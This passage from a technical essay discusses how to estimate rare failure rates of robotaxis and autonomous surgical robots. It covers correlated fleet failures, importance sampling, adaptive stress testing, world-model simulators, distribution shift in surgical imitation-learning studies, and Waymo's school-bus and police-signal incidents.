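Human drivers have different weaknesses, but a fleet of robotaxis runs the same software, so if one car fails in a situation, all of them may. Waymo cars entered closed lanes in bursts of this kind, with seven cars doing so on a single day in May. An earlier example is the recall of about 1,200 Waymo cars in May 2025 after minor collisions, which *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites from a Reuters report.

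When failures tend to occur together, a driving record provides less evidence than the same number of independent miles would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials that share the same conditions and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second car fails given that a first one has. If 1,000 cars drive in the same city on a given day and ρ is one in a thousand, the divisor is about 2. The fleet's 271 million miles would then provide as much evidence as about 136 million independent miles.

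For most of the crashes in Waymo's record, this correction is probably small. Nearly half its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, usually with another driver running into the Waymo car, and those drivers have no software in common. The correction matters more for failures that haven't happened yet. A power cut that puts out every traffic signal in a city is in effect one trial, even if a thousand cars drive through it. A fleet could drive a billion miles and encounter only two or three such events. After three events without a failure, the zero-failure bound is 63%.

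Adding a second driving program, written by another team, does not shorten the testing needed to show that a system is very reliable. If each program failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli reject this calculation for aircraft. Independence needs its own evidence, and observing how often two good programs fail together takes as long as testing any other very reliable system. A second program may still be worth having, but multiplying the two failure rates gives only an untested estimate.

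### Operations and miles

The next table compares the two fields. The surgical rows assume one research programme performing ten operations a week, and the road rows assume Waymo's four million miles a week.

| Harm | Rate to match | Clean record needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injury | 1 in 200 operations | 598 operations | 14 months |
| A complication that occurs once in 1,000 operations | 1 in 1,000 operations | 2,995 operations | Nearly 6 years |
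| Injury crash | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles | Less than 2 days |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles | Less than 4 weeks |
| Death on the road | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 16 months |

A single operation carries far more risk than a single mile of driving, so researchers need far fewer operations than miles to detect an excess of harm. If anyone ran such a programme, ruling out an excess of bile duct injuries would take about as long as ruling out an excess of road deaths. A hospital can also restrict the programme to similar patients, so that one operation is a fair guide to the next. Road miles are plentiful but vary widely, and the hardest conditions may make up only a tiny fraction of them.

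The obstacle in surgery is getting permission to begin the trials. Waymo collected its miles while carrying paying passengers, and most of those miles were uneventful. Each of the 598 surgical trials would put a patient's bile duct at risk, and the policy may have been tested beforehand on as few as eight pig gallbladders, so a surgeon would need to be ready to take over.

A surgeon who takes over also changes what the trial measures. If she stops the policy just before it cuts the wrong duct, the patient is unharmed, but the operation should not count as a success. Counting every takeover as a failure is cautious, but some surgeons will step in when the policy would have managed. Kalra and Paddock describe the same difficulty with test drivers, whose employers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed. If surgeons took over in 5% of operations and a tenth of those takeovers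 prevented an injury, the policy's own injury rate would be 0.5%, the same as in Flum and colleagues' patients. A few hundred operations are enough to measure the takeover rate, but the share of takeovers that prevented an injury has to be estimated, because no one sees what the policy would have done.

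## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A surgical policy that needs thousands of trial operations, or a new driving program that needs hundreds of millions of miles, can complete them in a simulator without putting anyone at risk. A simulator is a program that calculates how the surroundings respond to each of the policy's commands. Engineers can run many copies of the simulator at once, but a failure that is rare on the road is just as rare in a faithful simulation. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failures more frequent in simulation while still estimating how often they would happen in reality.

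### The cost of waiting for chance

The plainest approach is Monte Carlo simulation. Engineers draw conditions at random, as often as they occur in real use, run the policy in them and count the failures. If the true probability of failure is R and they make n runs, the relative standard error of their estimate is

√((1 − R) / (R × n))

If a failure happens once in a million runs, estimating its rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by its square root, 10. Even then, the estimate is off by more than 10% about a third of the time.

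In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) tested racing programs in a simulator that took up to a minute per run. At a minute each, 100 million runs would take 190 years on one computer, or about ten weeks on 1,000, and engineers would have to repeat them for every new version of the software.

### The curse of rarity

Driving involves so many variables, and dangerous events are so infrequent, that most data contain very little information about those events. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

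Rarity also interferes with training. A neural network learns from batches of examples. For each example, the training program computes a small adjustment to every weight, then it applies the average across the batch. In uneventful driving, the adjustments related to avoiding a crash are mostly noise that cancels out over time, and only dangerous moments provide useful information. If one moment in a million is dangerous, only about one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples contains such a moment, and the other batches adjust the network mostly at random.

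Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. If dangerous events make up a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data, the variance of the averaged adjustment is at least 10ʳ times what it would be if the program kept only the dangerous examples and counted the rest as zero. For one event in a million, that is a factor of at least a million. They assume that uneventful examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an adjustment doesn't depend on whether the example was dangerous. They expect the second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training.

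The usual remedy for unbalanced data is to give the rare examples more weight, but according to Liu and Feng this works only up to a ratio of about 1,000 to one, and the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, a longer early version of their paper, point out that keeping only the crashes doesn't work either, because the network also needs near misses, which show how to avoid a crash. The problem gets harder as the car gets safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

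Liu and Feng also called hundreds of millions of test miles impractical. Waymo's fleet has since driven that far, though not with any single version of its software.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Engineers draw n scenarios from q, and each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

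R ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here F is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a car drives past a parked van. In one run in 100,000, a person steps out from behind the van, and the car hits them one time in ten, so R is one in a million. The engineers choose a q in which the person steps out in half of all runs. Each run in which the person steps out has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. In 2,000 runs, the person steps out about 1,000 times and the car hits them about 100 times. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, which is one in a million. Its standard error is just under 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to be as precise.

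Suppose the car has another defect, which nobody has thought of. It drives into the vehicle ahead one time in five in low sun, which also occurs in one run in 100,000. The true failure rate is then three in a million. Because the test still draws low sun only as often as it naturally occurs, about 998 out of 1,000 such studies would report a rate near one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. In the other two, the car would crash in low sun with no pedestrian present. That run has a weight of about 2, so it would raise the estimate to about one in 1,000. The average over many studies is correct, but almost every study underestimates the failure rate by a factor of three, and its standard error does not reflect this.

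If q leaves out low sun altogether, even the average is wrong. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that q must be above zero wherever a failure can occur. They encountered a related problem when they trained simulated traffic on crashes drawn from its own current behaviour. The traffic caused more and more crashes during training, yet the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate.

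Long scenarios are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Ten seconds of driving with a decision every tenth of a second has 100 steps. If the steps are independent and the square of each ratio averages 1.1, the square of the weight averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few runs with very large weights then dominate the estimate. According to the 2022 version of Liu and Feng's paper, this is why most importance-sampling tests of cars had covered only simple scenarios.

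### Searching for the likeliest failure

Importance sampling works well only when someone knows roughly where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing can find them. A separate program, the solver, controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as how a pedestrian moves or how large a sensor's error is. The solver receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses. Over many runs, it uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely path to a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box, so the method also works on systems whose inner workings are too complicated to analyse.

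Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each. In 18 encounters, the search found a run in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction, so following it brought them closer together. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received the same instruction to climb and stayed level with one another. The developers already knew of this flaw, which suggests the method finds real problems.

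The solver was trying to cause near collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In 75 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near collision about once in every 2,800. The search also did not show that the other 82 encounters were safe. As Lee and colleagues point out, either no near collision was possible in them or the solver failed to find one.

Researchers also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the solver for finding encounters in which one failed and the other succeeded. Among 2,700 encounters, the solver found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 22 in which only TCAS failed. Engineers could use the same method to look for situations that a new driving program handles worse than the previous release.

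Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The solver controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the solver learned to exploit this. A solver that used a deep neural network found more probable collisions in fewer simulator steps than the tree search Lee and colleagues had used. The test was easy because the researchers already knew about the weakness.

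They also gave the solver a hint by making the penalty larger when a run ended with the pedestrian far from the car. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that without such a hint, a solver may learn to choose only likely events and never find a failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the states it has reached and explores further from them. It found collisions without the hint in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods couldn't solve. So if a search finds no failures, the car may be safe, or the solver may have missed them.

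### Approaching a failure in stages

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to divide the failure into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose a rocket misses its landing pad once in a million flights. Engineers can estimate how often it lands a little off centre, then how often those flights end up further off, and so on. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the probability of a miss is their product, one in a million. With ideal sampling, about 32,000 runs give a standard error of 10% of the estimate.

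Neural bridge sampling, developed by Sinha and colleagues, replaces these sharp steps with a gradual shift from ordinary conditions to dangerous ones. It uses gradients to find changes in the conditions that make the outcome worse, and a neural network to reshape each stage so that it overlaps more with the next. The table compares it with plain Monte Carlo for the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000.

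| System tested | Failures per million runs | Typical error, plain | Typical error, neural bridge | Equivalent increase in plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-variable problem | 3.6 | 109% | 7% | 232 times |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 31% | 2.6 times |
| Rocket with the lower failure rate | 23 | 105% | 10% | 108 times |
| Rocket with the higher failure rate | 240 | 29% | 9% | 11 times |
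| Racing program A | About 25 | 104% | 48% | 4.8 times |
| Racing program B | About 9.5 | 98% | 35% | 7.8 times |

The gains are large for the rockets but modest for the systems that most resemble a learned driving policy. These figures are rough because they come from only ten repetitions. On the hill-climbing car, an older method that used sharp steps did worse than plain Monte Carlo because the conditions that led to failure formed a very irregular region.

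The two racing programs had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, so an average over ordinary runs would not have revealed that one failed badly more than twice as often as the other. The hill-climbing car had a neural-network controller that was formally proven to succeed from any permitted position if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random initial speed, which the proof didn't cover, it failed 16 times in a million runs.

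### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. Their simulated vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Because the other vehicles and moments keep their natural probabilities, most of the ratios in the weight are 1, which keeps the weight from growing too large.

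The curse of rarity also made this network hard to train. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers therefore discarded every moment when a crash could not happen within a short time, which removed 99.3% of the steps in one experiment, and joined the rest together. With this change, the network learned to cause crashes.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

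| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

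In the last two rows, a real car drove around an empty track while its software received simulated traffic, so its collisions were harmless. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from the university's test centre, claims a 99.99% reduction in test miles. This 10,000-fold reduction lies between the simulated and test-track ratios. These ratios count only test runs, not the computing used to train the traffic.

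Feng and colleagues varied mainly the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They suggest that others could add conditions such as weather by collecting more data. As it stands, the method would not have produced a freeway lane closed by cones, which Waymo's cars failed to recognise in 2026.

### Generated driving scenes

Most of these simulators gave the car the positions and speeds of other road users, sometimes with added errors. Such a simulator can't test a policy that steers from camera images, and it omits most perception failures even when testing other policies. Newer work therefore uses world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings, usually video, to generate the next images from the current ones and the policy's commands. In 2025 the British self-driving company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching views from several cameras and lets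 the user choose the weather and road layout. In 2026 Waymo described a world model that also generates laser-scanner readings.

An engineer can use a world model to place a flood or a fallen tree in front of the car without having recorded one. This helps find failures but not measure how often they occur, because estimating that rate with importance sampling requires p(x), the real probability of the scene. A world model generates scenes in proportions that depend on its training data and the user's instructions, so its output doesn't provide p(x).

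The curse of rarity also affects learned simulators. Ordinary driving data contains few skids and collisions, so a simulator trained on it is likely to be least reliable at predicting the events that matter most for testing.

### Tissue, blood and smoke

Cars and roads are mostly rigid, so a few equations describe their movement well. Tissue stretches, tears and sticks to instruments, and conventional surgical simulators need the stiffness and other properties of each material. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) states that even advanced simulators that can cut, stitch and cauterise lack realistic models of tissue made of several materials. Blood pools, clots and hides what lies beneath it. Smoke from a cutting current scatters the endoscope's light and drifts with the gas in the abdomen. A simulator can check an instrument's position without modelling most of these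 effects, as the one in the rabbit appendectomy study did at the entry ports.

Zbinden and colleagues trained a world model on recordings from a research version of the da Vinci robot. The model takes one image and 12 commands, and generates the next 1.2 seconds of video. The surgical policy receives the last generated image and issues new commands, and this repeats until the task succeeds or time runs out. Another network then classifies the video as a success or a failure. The run also counts as a failure if something physically impossible happens before the task succeeds, such as a gripper passing through an object.

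To see how closely the scores matched reality, they trained three policies and tested a half-trained and a fully trained version of each on four tasks with a needle and a practice pad. Each of the six versions attempted each task ten times on the real robot, and the simulated attempts began from the same images. Across the 24 pairs of real and simulated success rates, the correlation was 0.718 when people judged the generated videos and 0.756 when the network did. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated rates rose exactly in line with the real ones.) With human judgements, the correlation for individual tasks ranged from 0.47 for passing the needle between grippers to 0.84 for tying a knot. Some of the mismatch comes from the small number of real trials, because a success rate near 50% measured in ten trials has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

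The simulator was also too optimistic. Success rates were on average 14 percentage points higher in the generated videos than on the robot, or 15 when the network judged them. In some videos, the needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. The opposite error, a needle dropping out of a perfect grasp, was less common. When Zbinden and colleagues trained the model only on successful attempts and recoveries, the gap grew from 14 to 32.5 points. Apparently, a model trained on few examples of a needle slipping tends to generate videos in which the needle stays in the gripper.

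They also tried three steps of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. The policy succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones. This is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because one that counted every trial as a success would have been off by two trials instead of one. This version of the simulator probably overestimates success too, since the recordings used to build it included no failed attempts. The trials didn't test the effects of bleeding or smoke, because the organs didn't bleed and the steps used clips and scissors, which make no smoke.

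These scores are already useful for choosing which of several policies to try on the robot first, but they can't support a claim about rare harm. If a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts on the real robot, an error of several percentage points in the simulator is dozens of times larger than that failure rate.

*Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) describes a later surgical world model that covers more equipment, with training data from 32 datasets and nine kinds of robot. The paper says that measuring the quality of such models remains an open problem. Standard scores for generated video measure whether it resembles real video in general, so a video can score well even if an instrument moves convincingly in the wrong direction. For *Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025), a surgeon and two residents each rated 50 videos, partly on whether tissue stretched and bled realistically. Experts can spot obvious mistakes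 this way, but a video can look right and still show the wrong force or outcome.

### Checking the simulator

Engineers can validate a simulator piece by piece, for example by comparing measured braking distances on a wet road with the calculated ones. They can also replay the commands from a held-out real run and compare the result with the recording frame by frame, as *Open-H-Embodiment* does. But accurate parts can interact wrongly, and a replay only covers what the machine did, while a policy under test may choose different commands. Comparing success rates across several policies, as Zbinden and colleagues did, tests the whole loop but requires real trials.

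Feng and colleagues compared 3.15 million simulated episodes of trained traffic to 234 million of ordinary traffic and found matching rates for each type of crash. This shows that their sampling method gives the same results as a much longer simulation. Whether the simulation matches real roads is a separate question that depends on the driving data used to build it.

Errors in p(x) carry over to the estimated failure rate. If people step out from behind vans three times as often as the engineers assumed, the car in the earlier example hits someone three times in a million runs, while the reported rate is still one in a million with a 10% error. Sinha and colleagues warn of overconfidence for this reason. The engineers can correct the estimate without new runs by recalculating the weights. In the aircraft study, the simulated pilots received no early alert about nearby traffic, so Lee and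 colleagues judged that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were even rarer in reality than in their model.

A failure found by search is real if engineers can reproduce it on a test track, however unlikely the scenario is under p(x). But in city traffic, as Sinha and colleagues note, it is trivial to show that failures exist. A car in the next lane can always swerve at the last moment. Engineers therefore need p(x) to judge which failures are likely enough to fix. Even if the search finds no more failures, the controller may be unsafe, because the solver may have missed a failure or the simulator may not model its cause.

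Simulators are also hardest to validate on rare events, because there are few real examples to compare with their predictions. A large robotaxi fleet can partly solve this problem because it records enough near misses and minor collisions to test a simulator's predictions of them. Engineers can then extrapolate to deaths if they assume that the same model holds for both. A surgical team with data from only nine pig gallbladders has almost nothing to extrapolate from. To confirm a predicted rate of one serious injury in 1,000 operations, the team would still need roughly 3,000 injury-free operations, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

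## Variability within the permitted conditions

Real or simulated trials measure a policy's failure rate for the mix of scenes they contain. An ODD describes that mix in words such as "gallbladder" or "city street", but the policy's inputs are pixels, joint positions and sometimes forces. A scene can fit the description and still lack features the network learned to rely on.

A change in the background can be enough to make a learned controller fail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a small robot arm to take hold of the loose thread between stitches, which is part of a surgical assistant's job. They recorded all 160 demonstrations on a silicone pad surrounded by a blue surgical drape. When they removed the drape, exposing the table and other clutter around the pad, the success rate of one of their four policies fell from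 65% to 10%. In 18 of its 20 attempts, it made no coherent movement towards the thread. The pad, the thread and the task hadn't changed, and someone writing an ODD probably wouldn't have thought to list the drape.

### Appearance, geometry and rules

The missing drape is a small example of distribution shift. To describe other differences between training and use, we can write the camera image as o = g(s, v), where s is the position and shape of everything that matters to the task, and v is everything else that affects the image, such as colour, lighting and background. The correct command is a function of s and the rule in force, c, which the image might not show.

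| What changes | Correct command | In surgery | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (v) | Stays the same | Blood stains the tissue | The sun is low |
| Geometry (s) | Changes, by the same rule | The duct lies on the other side of the artery | A parked van narrows the lane |
| Rule (c) | Changes, even if the scene looks much the same | The surgeon wants the tissue held still instead of pulled | A police officer waves traffic through a red light |

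For changes in appearance and geometry, there is a simple limit on the damage. Let P be the distribution of starting scenes in testing and Q the distribution in use, and let D be half the sum of |P − Q| over all scenes. If the chance of failure in each particular scene stays the same, then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + D

Suppose a surgical policy fails in 1% of tests, but a tenth of a hospital's patients are of a kind that the tests excluded. D is 0.1, so the failure rate could be as high as about 11%. If the tests used silicone and the hospital operates on tissue, the two sets of scenes don't overlap, so D is 1 and the test results alone guarantee nothing. If a rule changes, even the assumption behind the formula can fail, because the same scene now needs a different command.

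A policy can also cause a shift when its own small errors accumulate. *SurgicAI* (2024), which describes a simulator for training robots to stitch, uses the term in this sense.

### Recovering from errors on eight gallbladders

The best-known surgical result, from Johns Hopkins, largely addresses that last problem. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their system ex vivo (outside the body) on eight pig gallbladders that it had not been trained on. It succeeded on all eight, but this is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

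The job consists of 17 tasks. One instrument grasps the neck of the gallbladder, and another places three clips on the left-hand tube, usually the duct, and cuts it. The second instrument then does the same to the right-hand tube, usually the artery. After each clip or cut, it returns to a starting position, where a person reloads it or changes the tool.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes a system with two networks. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five most recent endoscope images and outputs the next task in words, a flag for whether something needs correcting, and a corrective instruction such as "move the right arm to the right". The second network receives either the task or the corrective instruction, depending on the flag. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates about two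 seconds of movement.

The flag is useful because of what the training data contain. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and about 5,155 recoveries from 34 pig organs. For a recovery, the operator deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place and then recorded the movement back to the correct position. These recordings supply the corrections that ordinary demonstrations lack. To get hundreds of demonstrations from one organ, the operators used clips that didn't latch and stopped the scissors before they closed, and made a real cut only at the end.

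The system corrected itself about six times in each of the eight operations, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one recorded case the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to a single tube. The planner chose the right task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right corrective instruction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. This was evidently good enough, perhaps because the planner tried again three seconds later. If the mistakes were independent, three wrong instructions in a row would happen less than 3% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since each new set of images looks much like the last, but some wrong instructions may also do no harm.

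Kim and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), they ran it without corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, without fine-tuning the planner on verbal corrections, and as a single network with no planner. They conclude that the two-level design makes the policy better at recovering from bad positions. Zbinden and colleagues provide some separate evidence about the cameras, because they ran a single-camera version of the same system on pig gallbladders. In their generated videos, its failures included missing the duct and cutting the wrong tube. On the real robot it failed in two of nine trials, too few to attribute the failures to the missing cameras with any confidence.

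The eight organs differed in shape and colour, but people had removed much of the other variation beforehand. In the set-up that Hansen and colleagues describe for the training data, a person first dissected each organ until the duct and artery were clearly separate. A third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright, the endoscope stayed still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched. If Kim and colleagues chose their eight test organs in the same way, the result applies to roughly nine organs in ten.

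A branching artery changes the required tasks as well as the geometry. The list of 17 tasks assumes two tubes, so it is wrong when there are three, and a policy that follows it flawlessly leaves a vessel unclipped or torn. Changes in appearance seem to have been less of a problem for this system. It kept working when the team dyed the scene red to imitate blood, which it had never seen in training, but the project page presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

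### From a suture pad to pig tissue

A later study from the same laboratory shows that much of the success may come from training on real organs. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to pick up a needle with a da Vinci robot, using demonstrations recorded only on a suture pad. They then tested the policies on the pad, on pig liver and gallbladder, and on chicken breast with fake blood, with 20 attempts on each.

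The table shows the results for ACT, one of the three networks tested. ACT is a compact design that learns from scratch and outputs short sequences of movements.

| Training data | Suture pad | Pig tissue | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations on the pad | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1,000 demonstrations on the pad | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 500 on the pad, 500 surgical videos with all motion set to zero | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
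| 500 on the pad, 500 surgical videos with estimated motion | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| The same, plus the needle's position at the start | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Going from the pad to pig tissue mostly changes the appearance. The needle and the movement needed to lift it stay the same, though the tissue surface is less flat. Doubling the demonstrations made the policy slightly better on the pad but no better on tissue, where successes across all three networks fell from 11 in 60 to 5 in 60. That drop could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more of the same data would eventually have worked.

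Surgical video did help. Recordings of real operations are plentiful, but they don't include the robot's movements, which imitation learning needs. Chen and colleagues estimated them by adjusting a computer model of the instrument until its image matched each frame. The policy learns from the change in position between frames, so a constant error in the estimates cancels out. This matters because the estimated positions were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres for the needle holder and 9.5 for the scissors, which seems far too much for surgery. The accurate demonstrations on the pad also had twice the weight of the videos in training.

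The third row of the table is a control to test whether seeing tissue is enough to raise success. With the motion set to zero, the videos raised success on the two kinds of tissue by an average of only 2.5 percentage points over the three networks, compared with 16.7 points with estimated motion. Chen and colleagues conclude that visual variety alone doesn't explain the gain. The control may be too harsh, though, because a motion of zero is still a label, and training on it in effect taught these policies to stop whenever they saw tissue.

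Their second task was to cut a clipped duct or artery with scissors, after training on 700 demonstrations with an artificial gallbladder. They also tested "abnormal" organs, in which the duct and artery had swapped places or were not fully dissected. Before the team added video, the three networks together succeeded in 7 of 60 attempts on normal pig organs and 10 of 60 on abnormal ones, so the anatomy made no visible difference. The policies failed for more basic reasons, often misjudging depth or approaching the wrong tube. With 700 videos added, they succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts on normal organs and 24 of 60 on abnormal ones, a gap small enough to be chance.

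The videos added for this task came from Hansen and colleagues' recordings of pig gallbladders, filmed on the same kind of robot, so they were much closer to the test than video from an arbitrary hospital would be. But they left out organs with abnormal anatomy, so the improvement from 10 to 24 successes means that learning what tissue looks like also helped with arrangements absent from the videos.

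An average can hide a difference of this kind. With video, the ACT policy succeeded on 70% of normal organs and 50% of abnormal ones. If one organ in ten is abnormal, the policy's overall success rate is 68%, so a hospital that measured only the overall rate would see almost the same number whether or not it admitted abnormal cases.

### Bowel and thread

Other surgical policies have worked better on unfamiliar tissue. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to assist in bowel surgery. The surgeon uses an instrument to point to a piece of bowel. The robot grasps it, waits for the surgeon to take the other end, then pulls until the bowel is straight and keeps it taut. The team recorded only 120 demonstrations, all on an artificial bowel, and the policy used only the paired images from a stereo endoscope.

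The policy builds on ACT, adding a separate output network, or "expert", for each of the five phases of the task. Another small network estimates the current phase and mixes the experts' outputs accordingly. The policy completed 17 of 20 attempts on the artificial bowel, against 10 of 20 for plain ACT. On pig bowel outside the body, with no further training, it completed 12 of 15. In two of the three failures, it grasped two loops of bowel instead of one.

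| Task and policy | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the thread, ACT | Drape removed | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Taking the thread, π0 | Drape removed | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Lifting a needle, ACT | Suture pad to pig tissue | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Grasping bowel, ACT with experts | Artificial to pig bowel | 17 of 20 | 12 of 15 |
| Grasping bowel, ACT with experts | New target, dim light, partly hidden bowel or new camera angle | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
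| Cutting a duct or artery, ACT with video | Normal to abnormal anatomy | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Replacing an artificial surface with real tissue thus severely degraded one policy and barely affected another. One likely reason is that a loop of bowel fills much of the picture and the jaws can close on it in many places, whereas a needle is thin and leaves little room for error. The artificial bowel may also have looked more like real bowel than the suture pad looked like real tissue. Neither study tested these explanations.

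Mazza and colleagues describe their design as more robust to changed conditions. In the mixed test in the fifth row, with five attempts for each change, plain ACT succeeded in 6 of 20. Both policies therefore had four fewer successes in 20 attempts when the conditions changed. The experts improved the policy overall but didn't make it less sensitive to change in this test. Adding varied data may have reduced that sensitivity. After the team trained the policy on 50 further demonstrations from random camera angles, it succeeded in 18 of 22 attempts from angles it had not seen.

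A larger model isn't a reliable remedy either. π0, which had already been trained on recordings of many kinds of robot, was the best of Wang and colleagues' four policies and among the least affected by the missing drape, but it was the weakest of three in Chen and colleagues' tests. Mazza and colleagues tried a successor, π0.5, which completed none of 20 attempts even on the artificial bowel. They attribute this to having too few demonstrations for a model of that size, though Wang and colleagues had only 40 more.

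Human partners can also compensate for a policy's errors. In a further trial, Wang and colleagues' π0 policy worked with a surgeon stitching a practice pad and handled 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%. The same policy had managed 75% in the stricter test with a stationary thread. In the trial with the surgeon, she could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as she might for a human assistant. The two failures occurred when the policy's error was too large for her to correct this way.

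### Stopped school buses

Some failures on the road within the permitted conditions have involved objects that look highly standardised. American school buses, for example, are large and yellow, with flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side. When the lights and arm are in use, drivers must generally stop, usually in both directions unless a median divides the road.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and its lights and stop arm weren't visible from the car's position. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo completed a software remedy that month and filed a recall in December.

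In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into incidents after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation and someone to pursue it, so citations give at most a lower limit on the number of violations. Schools also close for much of the summer, which leaves about six months of term between March and November. The choice of March as the starting point also suggests that citations may have continued for some months after the remedy.

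If a delivery van were stopped in the same place, the car would be right to wait a moment and then drive round it. Doing the same with a school bus is illegal and more dangerous than it looks, because children cross in front of the bus expecting traffic to have stopped. So the car may measure the position of every object correctly and still do the wrong thing, if it applies the rule for an ordinary obstruction. The Atlanta case fits this description only partly because, if Waymo's account is right, the signs that showed which rule applied were out of view.

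### Officers who override the lights

Waymo's recall of November 2026 concerned manual traffic control, in which one person can impose and lift a rule with a gesture. In the collision on 8 May that led to the recall, the car had recognised the police officer's signal but drove off once crossing traffic had hidden the officer, so better recognition of the signal would not have been enough.

If two situations produce the same input but require opposite commands, any policy that uses only that input must be wrong in one of them, however many examples it has trained on. For example, suppose an intersection looks clear, but in one of every 1,000 such cases a hidden officer has told the car to wait. The policy with the lowest average error drives on every time, which is right in 99.9% of cases but wrong in every case that involves an officer.

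More examples can't fix this, but the two situations will no longer produce the same input if the system stores the officer's instruction and keeps it in force until something cancels it. The designer must then decide what cancels the instruction, because a car that keeps waiting after the officer has left will block the intersection.

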